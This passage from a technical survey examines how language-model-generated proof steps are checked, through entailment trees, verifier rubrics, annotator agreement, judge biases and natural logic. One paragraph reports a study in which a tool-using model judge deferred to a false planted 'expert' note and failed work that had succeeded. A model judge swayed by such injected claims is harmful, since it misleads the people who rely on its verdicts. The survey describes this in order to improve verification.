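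|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Oracle generator | 66.3% | 75.2% |

The oracle generator added 29.2 points and the oracle verifier 0.8. The verifier's small gain doesn't show that checking is easy, because a verifier can only choose among the steps it gets and can't help when the generator hasn't suggested the right one. When the generator did suggest the right steps, the oracle verifier added 8.9 points.

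The oracle verifier was also far from perfect. It recognized reference steps, but relied on the ordinary verifier for any step that differed even slightly from the reference. The test therefore measures how well the system rebuilds known trees, not how often the verifier accepts an invalid step. That evidently happened a lot, since 23% of the steps in the hand-labelled sample were invalid.

The test suggests asking the generator for more varied steps, because NLProofS sometimes repeated a suggested step with the premises swapped. Its proofs were also slightly shorter than the reference proofs, averaging 2.9 steps compared with 3.2.

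### Working backwards from the hypothesis

In a backward search, every sentence the model writes is an attempt to support the hypothesis, and the search can begin without a complete set of facts. But the model may propose false premises, so the system has to check the premises as well as the inference.

*Entailer* does this with a single T5 model that has three tasks: to propose premises for a hypothesis, to say whether a sentence is true, and to say whether a step is valid. For the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, it might propose "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". The model's probability of answering "true" serves as its belief in each sentence. The system then calculates two scores:

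```
proof score of H  =  score of premise 1 × score of premise 2 × … × belief in the step
score of H        =  the larger of the direct belief in H and its proof score
```

The system keeps a proof only if the proof score is higher than the model's direct belief, and then tries to prove each premise in the same way. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model's direct belief that a suit of armour conducts electricity is 0.60. It proposes that the armour is made of metal (0.95) and that metals conduct electricity (0.98), and its belief in the step is 0.97. The proof score is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90, so the system keeps the proof. Next, it looks for a proof that the armour is made of metal. If the best one scores 0.91, the system discards it because the direct belief in that premise, 0.95, is higher, and the branch ends there.

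The proof therefore stops at premises the model rates as likely to be true, even if a reader would doubt them. Because the scores are multiplied, each extra premise slightly lowers the overall score, which works against EntailmentBank's rule of explicitness. Checking premises with the model that proposed them is also risky. In one proof, the conclusion that desert plants grow closer together followed validly from the premise that lack of water forces them to, but the premise is false and the model had rated it true.

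When Entailer chose answers based on their proofs, it got 75.2% right on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Asking the model directly whether each answer was true gave the same score, so the proofs showed the reasons for answers without improving accuracy. Six people also compared 100 of Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier system. They said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of the Entailer proofs and 34% of the Macaw explanations, and judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct. All 100 proofs were for correct answers, so both systems would probably score lower on a sample that included wrong answers.

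On 51 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, the proof led to a wrong answer although the direct answer was right. Since the two methods scored the same overall, the proofs must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. The builders attributed 33% of the 51 failures to false beliefs, 20% to faulty questions and 47% to bad reasoning. The reasoning errors came in several kinds:

| Error | Share of the 51 | Example |
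|---|---|---|
| A premise nearly repeats the hypothesis | 20% | – |
| The conclusion simply doesn't follow | 10% | New leaves begin to grow in fall, because old leaves fall then and new leaves grow. |
| One possible means becomes a necessary one | 9% | Cooking requires a fire, because it requires heat and fire can heat things. |
| A general rule has an exception | 8% | Strawberries often have seeds inside, because fruits often do. |

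In *NELLIE*, Weir, Clark and Van Durme replace the model's confidence with a stricter stopping rule. A branch may end only at a sentence that follows from a fact in a corpus or from the question's own text. To prove a sentence, the system first looks for a corpus fact that entails it. If there is none, it splits the sentence into two premises that would together prove it, and tries to prove each in the same way. It writes about 100 possible splits at a time. Most fail because the corpus doesn't support both premises, so the system steers the model towards facts in the corpus by either supplying a retrieved fact as the first premise and having the model write only the second, or having it fill in a template such as "… is a kind of …" that matches the style of the corpus. Several entailment models then discard bad splits, and a belief check like Entailer's removes premises that the model considers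 false.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, this version of the system correctly answered 71.4% of the questions behind EntailmentBank's test trees. The retrieved first premises contributed 3 to 4 percentage points, and the templates contributed 1 to 1.5. Entailer answered 48.7% correctly with a model of the same size and 73.2% with an 11-billion-parameter model.

NELLIE's proofs must end at stored facts, and sometimes it can't find such a proof of the right answer. This was the most common reason for failure among 136 questions it got wrong. A proof that ends at true facts can still contain invalid steps. NELLIE concluded that planting a tree harms an ecosystem from the premises that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Both premises are true, but only some human activities do harm. In another proof, it concluded that sound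 can travel only through solids, because sound travels only through matter and solids are made of matter. Weir and colleagues read 50 proofs of correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had an incomplete step.

*FRVA* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two directions. A forward generator derives conclusions from premises, while a backward generator takes a conclusion and one premise and suggests the other premise. The system uses each generator to check the other's steps. In the Charlie example, the forward step goes from "Charlie is blue" and "blue people are kind" to "Charlie is kind". The backward step goes from "Charlie is kind" and "blue people are kind" to "Charlie is blue", which is not a valid inference, since Charlie might be kind for another reason. Agreement between the directions suggests that the sentences belong together, but it can't establish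 that the forward step is valid.

FRVA got 34.4% of the trees exactly right with distractors, only 1.1 points more than NLProofS. When Fan and colleagues added the parts one by one, the score rose from 31.5% to 34.7%, with the backward generator accounting for 0.2 points of this and the cross-checking for 1.2. Among 50 of FRVA's wrong trees, 42% had missing or superfluous facts, and 22% repeated a premise as a conclusion or derived the same thing twice. Both faults were already common in EntailmentWriter three years earlier. The remaining 36% differed in shape from the reference, which the scoring can't handle well.

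### Finding facts that nobody supplied

When the facts have to come from a corpus, searching for sentences that resemble the hypothesis works for facts near the top of the tree but often misses those further down. For example, the astronaut proof needs "a human is a kind of animal", which has almost nothing in common with a hypothesis about oxygen and backpacks.

In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore search again before every step. Their system, IRGR, looks for sentences that fit both the hypothesis and the step it has just written. Before the first step, it finds the first 15 or so facts using the hypothesis alone, then uses those facts to search for more. If it finds "animals need oxygen to breathe" early, it can use that fact to find the sentence about humans and animals.

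EntailmentWriter's single search found all the necessary facts for only 34.7% of the trees, so the generator was missing facts for most proofs. IRGR found them all for 51.5%. With a much smaller model, IRGR got 11.5% of the trees exactly right, compared with 2.9% for EntailmentWriter. Removing the repeated searches lowered IRGR's score to 8.2%, and also removing the two-stage first search lowered it to 3.2%, so the better first search contributed more than the later ones.

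The table compares exact trees for all the systems, each with a T5 model of about 737 million parameters:

| System | Needed facts only | With distractors | From the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (2021) | 33.5% | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| IRGR (2022) | 32.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| MetGen (2022) | 36.5% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| NLProofS (2022) | 38.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| FRVA (2024) | 40.3% | 34.4% | 7.5% |

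IRGR scores near the bottom in the first two columns but highest in the third, where finding facts matters most. The other systems used the 25 sentences that EntailmentWriter's search had found, so their scores in the last column mostly reflect which facts were missing from those sentences.

T5 could read only about 25 sentences at once. Many current models could probably read the whole corpus, which would remove the need for a search but leave the generator with thousands of distractors. Distractors made o4-mini's proofs worse, which suggests that choosing the facts beforehand is still worthwhile.

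Ghosal and colleagues had a different problem with their image captions, because no corpus was sure to contain the missing facts. Their system searches two large collections of everyday knowledge and tests each fact by what it does to the caption. For the frisbee example, it works like this:

1. It sorts the nouns of the caption and the hypothesis into related groups, such as dog and animal, or frisbee, toy and plastic, and looks for facts about each group.
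2. It combines the caption with each fact separately. "A frisbee is a plastic toy" turns it into "a dog is jumping for a plastic toy in the snow".
3. It keeps the fact only if the new sentence is closer in meaning to the hypothesis than the caption was, and if a separate entailment model judges that the new sentence entails the hypothesis.
4. It ranks the remaining facts by closeness and adds them one after another. At each turn it also tries one further inference from the result, and it accepts a new sentence only if that brings the chain closer to the hypothesis than before.

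Closeness here means the similarity between two sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the sentences' meaning. It measures whether sentences are about similar things, so a high score doesn't show that one follows from the other. In one example, the caption describes a man getting a skateboard up on a big rock, and the hypothesis is that the skateboarder is near a rock. The version of the system without outside facts, which also ranks sentences by closeness, generated "person skateboarding on a rock" as an intermediate conclusion. This is close to the hypothesis but doesn't follow from the caption, because the man could lift his skateboard onto the rock without riding it.

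The entailment test in step 3 also has two weaknesses. If the caption already entails the hypothesis, almost any fact will pass, because the entailment still holds after the fact is added. This is probably how "a hand is part of the arm" got into the proof about the swimmer. The test is also too strict for long proofs. It requires the caption and one fact to entail the hypothesis, so the entailment model has to infer every other step by itself. This is possible in the proof about the dog in the snow, where each fact replaces a word or two. In the astronaut proof, the sentence about humans and animals would probably fail, because it helps only when combined with other facts.

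One alternative is to let the generator write the missing facts. Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of EntailmentWriter that receives only a question and its answer and writes every sentence of the tree itself. In a sample of its trees for unfamiliar questions, about 35% were valid and substantive. One of these showed that cheese won't melt in the fridge because it stays cold there. Facts written this way fit the proof, but they are less likely to be true than retrieved facts, which may not fit.

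A builder can also add facts to the corpus. When Weir and colleagues added everyday facts such as "a suit of armour is made of metal" to NELLIE's corpus, the system's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 11 to 12 points without retraining. If a proof fails because a fact is missing, adding the fact by hand may be the quickest fix.

### Making the model declare what each step uses

Since so many bad steps use something they don't cite, it helps to make the generator list its inputs in a form that a program can read. EntailmentWriter's strings already did this with labels such as "sent2" and "int1". Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, use a stricter format, in which the model writes a small record for each step alongside its explanation in words. For the last step of Charlie's proof, the record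 would look roughly like this:

```
id:            step3
dependencies:  [step2, F2, R3]
rule:          modus ponens
conclusion:    Quiet(charlie)
```

Each step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps it small, and the last conclusion must match the statement to be proved. A program can check these conditions and detect citations of missing or later steps without understanding the content. The record also allows each step to be checked separately, and Chen and colleagues use an automatic prover to check whether each conclusion follows from its dependencies.

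They used the results to train Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on ProverQA's logic problems. A correct answer earned the full reward of 1 only if every step passed, and 0.3 if any step failed. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for the answer alone, and a third version that had to write complete proofs in Lean, a formal proof language. These are the results on the hard problems:

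| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| Step records | 93.0% | 76.1% |

Answer accuracy hardly differed, but the step records more than tripled the share of solutions with sound reasoning. The Lean version had the same reward scheme, so the reward alone doesn't explain the gain. Writing full Lean proofs was too hard for a model of this size, and the few proofs that ran were often a single command barely related to the explanation. The experiment doesn't show how much the records would help without the reward.

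The soundness figures are approximate because they come from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which solved few of the longer problems in Juran and colleagues' tests. A record can also pass when the explanation next to it contains an error, because the prover checks only the formula. ProverQA supplies a formula for each premise, but a text about mosquitoes has no such formulas.

For open language, the conclusion would have to be an English sentence, and the record would need one more field for facts that nobody supplied:

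```
id:            step1
dependencies:  [sent4, sent9]
added fact:    none
conclusion:    Planting trees decreases soil erosion.
```

The extra field lets the model mark anything it adds, so a reviewer knows which sentences to look up. Using the list of dependencies, a verifier can first judge a step from the listed sentences alone and, if the step fails, judge it again with the full text. A step that passes only the second time probably lacks a citation, as many of EntailmentWriter's steps did. If a step fails both times, either the inference is wrong or a fact it needs is missing from both the list and the text.

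## Judging a single step in words

Once a step lists the sentences it uses, a reviewer only has to decide whether the conclusion follows from them. Careful people often disagree about this because they understand a word differently or differ over how much a step may leave unsaid.

### Disagreement among people

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five collections, including SNLI, and showed every pair to 50 people. Each person assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second one was. They then removed raters whose answers agreed poorly with everyone else's or who had rated too few pairs. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

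If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should cluster around a single value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted ten ratings they had held back. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but the ratings for 20% of pairs formed two substantial groups. Allowing for extra groups generally improved the predictions, so a few mistaken ratings can't explain these splits.

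People disagreed even about the meaning of a single word, such as whether swatting something is always forceful or whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true. A step from "he confessed that he took the money" to "he took the money" would probably divide reviewers too.

Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. In a second experiment, they saw either two words, two sentences containing those words, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When raters read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group remained undecided. Fatigue from reading longer texts could also increase disagreement. But tired raters should scatter their answers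 at random, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found more splitting into groups with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. The experiment, which they call exploratory, gives some support to showing a reviewer only the sentences that a step cites.

When reviewers disagree about a step, one side may simply be wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a case where annotators disagreed although usually only one label was correct. They had trouble imagining a scenario other than the obvious one. A reviewer who approves the step from "a dog is jumping for a frisbee" to "a dog is catching a frisbee" makes the same mistake, and the step would still be invalid if most reviewers approved it.

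### What a yes-or-no question leaves open

Reviewers who agree on what the words mean can still answer "does it follow?" differently, because the question doesn't specify how much background knowledge they may use or how large a gap they may overlook. It also doesn't specify what to do about a false or superfluous premise.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an early dispute over whether to define in advance what counts as a valid inference. In 2005, Zaenen and others wanted a precise definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated what a sentence entails from what a speaker suggests. Manning replied in 2006 that judging inferences should feel natural to people without training. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning and want models to predict the whole spread of human judgments instead of one right answer. That suits a program that has to understand ordinary speech, but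 someone checking a proof has to accept or reject each step. Knowing that 60% of people would accept a step doesn't help the checker much without knowing what bothered the other 40%.

Crowdworkers labelled each inference step for *Entailer* as true, false or unsure. Three people judged each step, and three more judged it if the first three reached no majority. Even then, 282 of the 3,673 steps had no majority.

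### A rubric for one step

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, replaced the single question with several narrower ones. They took three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments:

- Relevance: whether a premise is true makes a difference to whether the conclusion is true. "Birds have wings" is more relevant to "birds can fly" than "the earth has oxygen" is.
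- Acceptability: the audience has good reason to accept the premise. For science questions, the annotators scored this as factuality.
- Sufficiency: the premises together give enough grounds for believing the conclusion. How much is enough depends on the subject and the audience.

Weir and colleagues adopt the audience that Manning described, people who are "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed" and who use ordinary background knowledge.

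They also score redundancy, because a search program wastes time if it has to prove the same information twice. A premise is redundant if removing it makes no difference while the other premises remain.

Every score runs from 1 to 5, and 5 is always best, so a premise with 5 for redundancy adds entirely new information. These are the conditions for scoring a premise:

| Scale | Conditions |
|---|---|
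| Factuality | 1 if completely false; 5 if true in nearly all cases and the exceptions don't matter here |
| Relevance | 1 if it mentions nothing that the hypothesis mentions; at most 2 if no conceivable proof would need it; 2 if removing it changes nothing; 3 if removing it changes very little |
| Redundancy | 1 if it rewords another premise; at most 2 if the other premises already provide its support; no penalty for repeating the question |

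The annotator then scores the sufficiency of the whole step. More than 30 conditions guide this, many of which cap the score:

| Sufficiency | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | A premise isn't a complete sentence, uses "this" or "such" to refer to another premise, or contains "therefore"; the premises contradict the conclusion; none of them contributes anything |
| At most 2 | The step contains a logical error; a premise restates the conclusion; nothing directly links an effect to its supposed cause; at least two of these apply: a redundant premise, an untrue one, an irrelevant one, missing information; only one useful premise is left after removing the others, and it doesn't fully support the conclusion |
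| At most 3 | A premise has 2 or less for factuality or relevance; a ten-year-old couldn't fill the gap; only one useful premise is left; proving one premise would prove all the others; the premises only repeat evidence from the question (usually); one premise is false but the step is otherwise perfect |
| At most 4 | A premise has 3 or less on any scale; a ten-year-old could fill the gap; the premises make two separate arguments and at least one has a gap; two premises are enough and a third is superfluous |
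| 5 | Nothing is missing, redundant or ambiguous |

A premise may restate the conclusion if another premise connects the two wordings. If a question asks for the "best" explanation, the annotator ignores the word "best".

A step passes if its sufficiency score is 4 or 5, but a step that fails may still be logically valid. The proof that a rabbit has six legs, for example, can score at most 3 because of its false premise. A reviewer should therefore keep the separate scores, which show whether to repair a premise or the inference.

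Weir and colleagues gave GPT-4 some worked examples, including several attempts to prove that a suit of armour conducts electricity:

| Premises | Sufficiency | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Armour is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | 5 | – |
| Armour is made of iron; iron is a metal; metal conducts electricity | 4 | Armour isn't always made of iron |
| An item conducts electricity if its material does; metal conducts electricity | 3 | No premise connects armour with metal |
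| Armour is made of iron; iron is a metal | 2 | No premise connects metal with electricity |
| Metal conducts electricity; a suit of armour conducts electricity | 2 | The second premise restates the conclusion |

The third and fourth attempts each lack one premise, but only one of them got a 3. So even the people who wrote the rubric did not apply it entirely consistently.

### The Grand Canyon step

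One of the annotated examples answers the question of which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion does. These are the premises, slightly reworded, with their scores:

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: One change in the landscape of the Grand Canyon is that it has widened. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P2: Landscapes can change through erosion, among other processes. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
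| P3: The Grand Canyon is itself a landscape. | 5 | 3 | 5 |

P2 establishes only that erosion can change a landscape. Deposition, the laying down of sediment, can also change a landscape, and it is one of the wrong answers to the question. If "deposition" replaces "erosion" throughout, the premises are still true and the argument is no worse, but it supports a wrong answer. A hurried reader might miss this flaw and accept the step because all three original premises are true and on topic.

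The score follows from the conditions:

1. P3 has a relevance score of 3, so the step can get at most 4.
2. The premises don't say that erosion widened this canyon. A ten-year-old could hardly be expected to supply that, so the maximum is 3.
3. The missing information comes on top of a premise that adds almost nothing, and two flaws bring the maximum down to 2.

The annotators gave the step a 2 overall. They called P3 redundant in their comment but gave it 5 for redundancy. A lower redundancy score would have been more consistent, since P1 already mentions the canyon's landscape. The overall score would not change, because the rule about effects with no direct link to their cause also limits it to 2.

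Adding "erosion made the Grand Canyon wider" would not help, because this premise restates the conclusion. A better step explains how the widening happened:

```
Water and wind wear away the walls of the Grand Canyon.
Erosion is the wearing away of rock by water and wind.
A canyon becomes wider when its walls wear away.
```

Each of these sentences is something a reviewer can look up, and deposition can't take the place of erosion in them.

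### How well annotators agreed

Four of the researchers used the rubric to annotate about 1,000 steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had proposed during searches for proofs. There were 267 steps for science questions and 775 for HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts from Wikipedia. Two people scored each step independently. Weir and colleagues compared their agreement with that in two earlier collections whose annotators had received only very general instructions:

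| Collection | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric | .79 | .53 |
| *Entailer* steps | .70 | .34 |
| Steps written by GPT-3 | .61 | .31 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. The correction matters because only 27% of the steps in the new collection passed, and two people who each passed 27% of steps at random would agree about 61% of the time.

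The higher agreement can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because its annotators had written it and practised on examples together, and they judged different steps from those in the earlier collections. They put most of their disagreements down to human error, such as overlooking a condition, and settled them by discussion. People using a rubric may still understand a word like "swat" differently, but the rubric can make it easier to trace a disagreement to a particular condition.

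At least one premise was irrelevant in 49% of the steps and redundant in 36%. Of the steps with factuality scores, 28% had a false premise. The low pass rate partly reflects the choice of material, because some of the steps were attempts to prove wrong answers. None of these passed in the science set, because a valid step can reach a false conclusion only from a false premise, and a false premise is enough to fail a step. In the HotpotQA set, some steps towards wrong answers passed because the annotators didn't score factuality there. They thought it unreasonable to expect an audience to know facts like an actor's year of birth.

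### Automatic judges on the same steps

Weir and colleagues then had models sort the steps into good and bad. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are good, and recall is the share of good steps that the judge accepts. A search program suffers more from accepting a bad step than from losing a good one, so they combined the two in a score that gives more weight to precision:

```
F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)
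```

These are results for some of the judges, in percent:

| Judge | Precision, science | Recall, science | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with rubric and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| GPT-4 with rubric only | 59 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| GPT-4 with a short question | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| ChatGPT with rubric and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 35 |
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
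| Small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

No judge reached 70. The GPT models were 2023 versions, so the scores don't estimate how well current models would do.

The recall figures fit a total of 72 good steps among the 267 in the science set, or 27%. Out of 100 such candidates, 27 are good and 73 are bad, and the judges would sort them roughly like this:

| Judge | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected |
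|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with rubric and examples | 24 | 3 | 20 | 53 |
| Small classifier | 15 | 12 | 7 | 66 |

GPT-4 keeps nearly all the good steps, but almost half of the steps it accepts are bad. The classifier accepts about a third as many bad steps but rejects nearly half of the good ones. That tradeoff is reasonable when the generator can easily propose more candidates, but less attractive for checking a finished proof, because a reviewer must spend time on every wrongly rejected step.

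The classifier, a RoBERTa model, was trained on thousands of labels that GPT-4 had produced with the rubric alone. At the same recall, its precision was 68%, against 59% for GPT-4 with the rubric alone. GPT-4 also tended to score steps too high. Although its instructions said that it was known for being strict and rarely gave a 5, Weir and colleagues had to count only its 5s as passes. When they also counted its 4s, as they did for human raters, GPT-4 with the examples accepted every good step in the science set, but its precision fell to 49%.

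The short question came from BaRDa, an earlier collection with a more lenient standard. The model must imagine that the premises are true and say whether the conclusion reasonably follows. One BaRDa example concludes that dogs can fly because dogs are birds and birds can fly, and the right answer is yes. Another concludes that cabbages are vegetables because both vegetables and cabbages are plants. Here the right answer is no, even though the conclusion is true. The model judges whether each premise is true in a separate question.

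When Weir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on BaRDa's own steps, the short question did better than the rubric, with an F0.5 of 83 against 76. With the rubric, 92% of the steps GPT-4 accepted were good by BaRDa's standard, but it accepted only 46% of the good ones. A judge's score thus depends partly on whether the judge applies the same standard as the annotators, so it helps to read their instructions before comparing two verifiers on a test set.

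### Using the judge in a search

To find out whether a better judge leads to better proofs, Weir and colleagues built TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE. It works backwards from a hypothesis:

1. It retrieves passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. If one of them entails the hypothesis, this branch is finished.
2. If the hypothesis rewords one that the search has already considered, it uses the proofs found for that one.
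3. Otherwise, a language model draws about 30 inferences from the passages and proposes about 40 sets of premises, or twice as many for the original hypothesis.
4. The program merges duplicates, and the judges filter out bad steps.
5. Each premise of a remaining step becomes a new hypothesis.

A search can expand up to 80 hypotheses, which could produce more than 3,000 candidate steps for a single answer. If the mix of good and bad steps were the same as in the science set, and ignoring duplicates, the small classifier would accept more than 200 bad steps and GPT-4 more than 600.

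The researchers ran TREEWISE once with judges trained on GPT-4's rubric scores and once with ordinary ones:

| Questions and source of facts | Correct answers, ordinary judges | Correct answers, trained judges | Tree score, ordinary judges | Tree score, trained judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree facts | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
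| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The gain in the first row is about 22 of the 340 questions. The tree score is GPT-4's rubric score for the weakest step in a tree. It is weaker evidence than the answers, because GPT-4 also supplied the labels for training the judges, which may just have learned to choose steps that GPT-4 scores highly. But a simpler system that wrote its trees step by step, without a search, did slightly worse on HotpotQA with the trained judges, falling from 49.4% to 47.5%.

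### Keeping facts and logic apart

For science questions, the rubric's sufficiency score combines the truth of the premises with the strength of the inference. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, keep them apart. They built REVEAL, a set of model-written reasoning chains for testing verifiers. The annotators first recorded whether a step was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs and inferences against the earlier steps. One example answers the question of whether California or Texas has more people:

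| Step | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Texas has 39.53 million people. | Fact | Wrong |
| 2. California has 39.24 million people. | Fact | Depends on the source |
| 3. So Texas has more people than California. | Inference | Correct |

Step 3 is correct because it follows from the two figures. A reviewer who marks it wrong because California has more people has misidentified where the error is.

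The annotators checked inferences and facts as separate tasks. When checking inferences, they assumed all stated facts were true. When checking facts, they compared one step at a time with up to three paragraphs. If a step contained both a fact and an inference, they assumed one was right while checking the other. They did not judge the logic of steps that followed a faulty inference.

This separation did not remove disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was .49 for facts and .46 for inferences, with five people judging each item. Of the answers, 18% had at least one step on which no three of the five agreed. Jacovi and colleagues put these answers in a separate set and tested verifiers only on the rest, which presumably makes the test easier than real checking.

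The main set has 1,002 answers, of which only 200 are correct throughout. Of its 1,250 inference steps, 1,063 (85%) are logically correct, so unsupported facts account for most of the failures. "Unsupported" means only that the retrieved paragraphs did not back up the step, so some of these facts may be true. A verifier that approved every inference would be right 85% of the time, so high accuracy alone does not show that a verifier can judge logic. The verifiers that Jacovi and colleagues tested, including GPT-3 and PaLM 2, struggled most with judging the logic of a step.

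Current models also differ in how strict they are. *TriQua* (2026), a paper on splitting texts into separate facts, uses two large models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, to check whether the original text entails each fact. GLM-5 was stricter in most cases on the same task. The pass rate for the same proofs is therefore likely to change when one judge replaces another.

### Biases of model judges

People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. Psychologists have documented this for decades, and language models do something similar. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies. In one from 2024, models asked to choose the valid conclusion favoured plausible conclusions, whether or not the logic supported them. A 2025 study found similar effects for a range of rules in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

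The bias also leads models to reject valid steps with unbelievable conclusions. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) tests this with Japanese syllogisms (two-premise arguments) that are valid but whose conclusions contradict common beliefs. Even advanced models had particular difficulty with them. A model with this bias might reject the inference about the six-legged rabbit without marking the false premise.

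Reasoning at length before answering may help a model judge a step. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs when they receive new information, and found a significant bias towards earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Revising beliefs is a different task from judging a step, so this result only suggests that extended thinking is worth trying.

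Good writing can also mislead a judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews evidence that models prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones and then justify the choice by praising the style. They also tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, adding an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the verdicts about as much as adding text written to persuade.

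That experiment also separates two effects that a single accuracy figure hides. A judge may become readier to say yes to everything, or it may become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. A standard measure of the second ability is d′:

```
d′ = z(share of good steps accepted) − z(share of bad steps accepted)
```

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For the science steps, GPT-4 with examples accepted 90% of the good steps and 27% of the bad ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. The small classifier accepted 57% of the good steps and 10% of the bad ones, which gives about 1.5. If the bell-curve assumption is reasonable, GPT-4 was better at telling good steps from bad, and the classifier had a higher F0.5 because it was stricter.

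A model judge can defer to someone else's opinion over its own evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested model judges that could use tools to inspect another program's work. In one case, the program had to move 200 rows of data to a new database, and two judges both confirmed that all the rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from a supposed expert saying that the work had failed. It deferred to the note and failed the program with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99. A second verifier checking a step should therefore not see the first one's verdict.

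For the same reason, it makes sense to keep the generator's explanation from the verifier and show it only the premises and the conclusion, as NLProofS does. This doesn't remove the bias towards believable conclusions, because the verifier still has to read the conclusion. A tester can look for that bias by replacing the meaningful words with invented ones:

```
Vegetables are plants. Cabbages are plants. So cabbages are vegetables.
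Wugs are daxes. Feps are daxes. So feps are wugs.
```

A judge that accepts the first argument and rejects the second is probably relying on what it knows about cabbages. The test works only for steps whose validity depends on form alone. The step about the canyon walls depends partly on what "wear away" means, so invented words would break it. Unfamiliar words can also confuse a model by themselves, as random characters did in the experiments of Roy and colleagues. The tester should therefore check that the judge still accepts valid arguments with invented words.

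## Checking a step by translating it into logic

A language model that judges a step in words may reject a valid inference because its conclusion is hard to believe, or accept an invalid one because it reads well. A logic program avoids both errors because it works only with formulas. Using one requires translating the step into formulas, running the check and relating the result back to the original sentences. A language model now usually does the translation, so the method still depends on a model's judgment, but about what a sentence means rather than whether it follows.

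### Comparing phrases in place

Natural logic needs the least translation. It leaves the sentences in English and treats a step as a series of small edits, such as replacing "dog" with "animal" or deleting "in the snow". Each edit gets a label for how the old phrase relates to the new one. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning developed a version with seven labels in the late 2000s:

| Relation | Example | Meaning |
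|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | Both apply to the same things |
| Forward entailment | dog, animal | The second is broader |
| Reverse entailment | animal, dog | The second is narrower |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | Exactly one applies to anything |
| Alternation | cat, dog | Never both, possibly neither |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | Always at least one, possibly both |
| Independence | hungry, dog | None of the above |

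The effect of an edit also depends on where the phrase is in the sentence. In a plain positive sentence, most positions are upward monotone, so a broader word can replace a narrower one. If a dog is jumping for a frisbee, then an animal is. After "not", "no" or "without", the position is downward monotone, and only a narrower word can replace a broader one. If no animal is jumping for a frisbee, then no dog is. "Every" creates one position of each kind, so "every dog is barking loudly" entails "every poodle is barking", which narrows "dog" and broadens "barking loudly".

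In a short proof with a negated sentence, the premise is "The boy didn't bring a toy to the park", and the hypothesis is "The boy didn't bring a red frisbee to the park".

| Edit | Relation between the phrases | Relation between the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "toy" becomes "frisbee" | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment, because of "didn't" |
| "frisbee" becomes "red frisbee" | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment, because of "didn't" |

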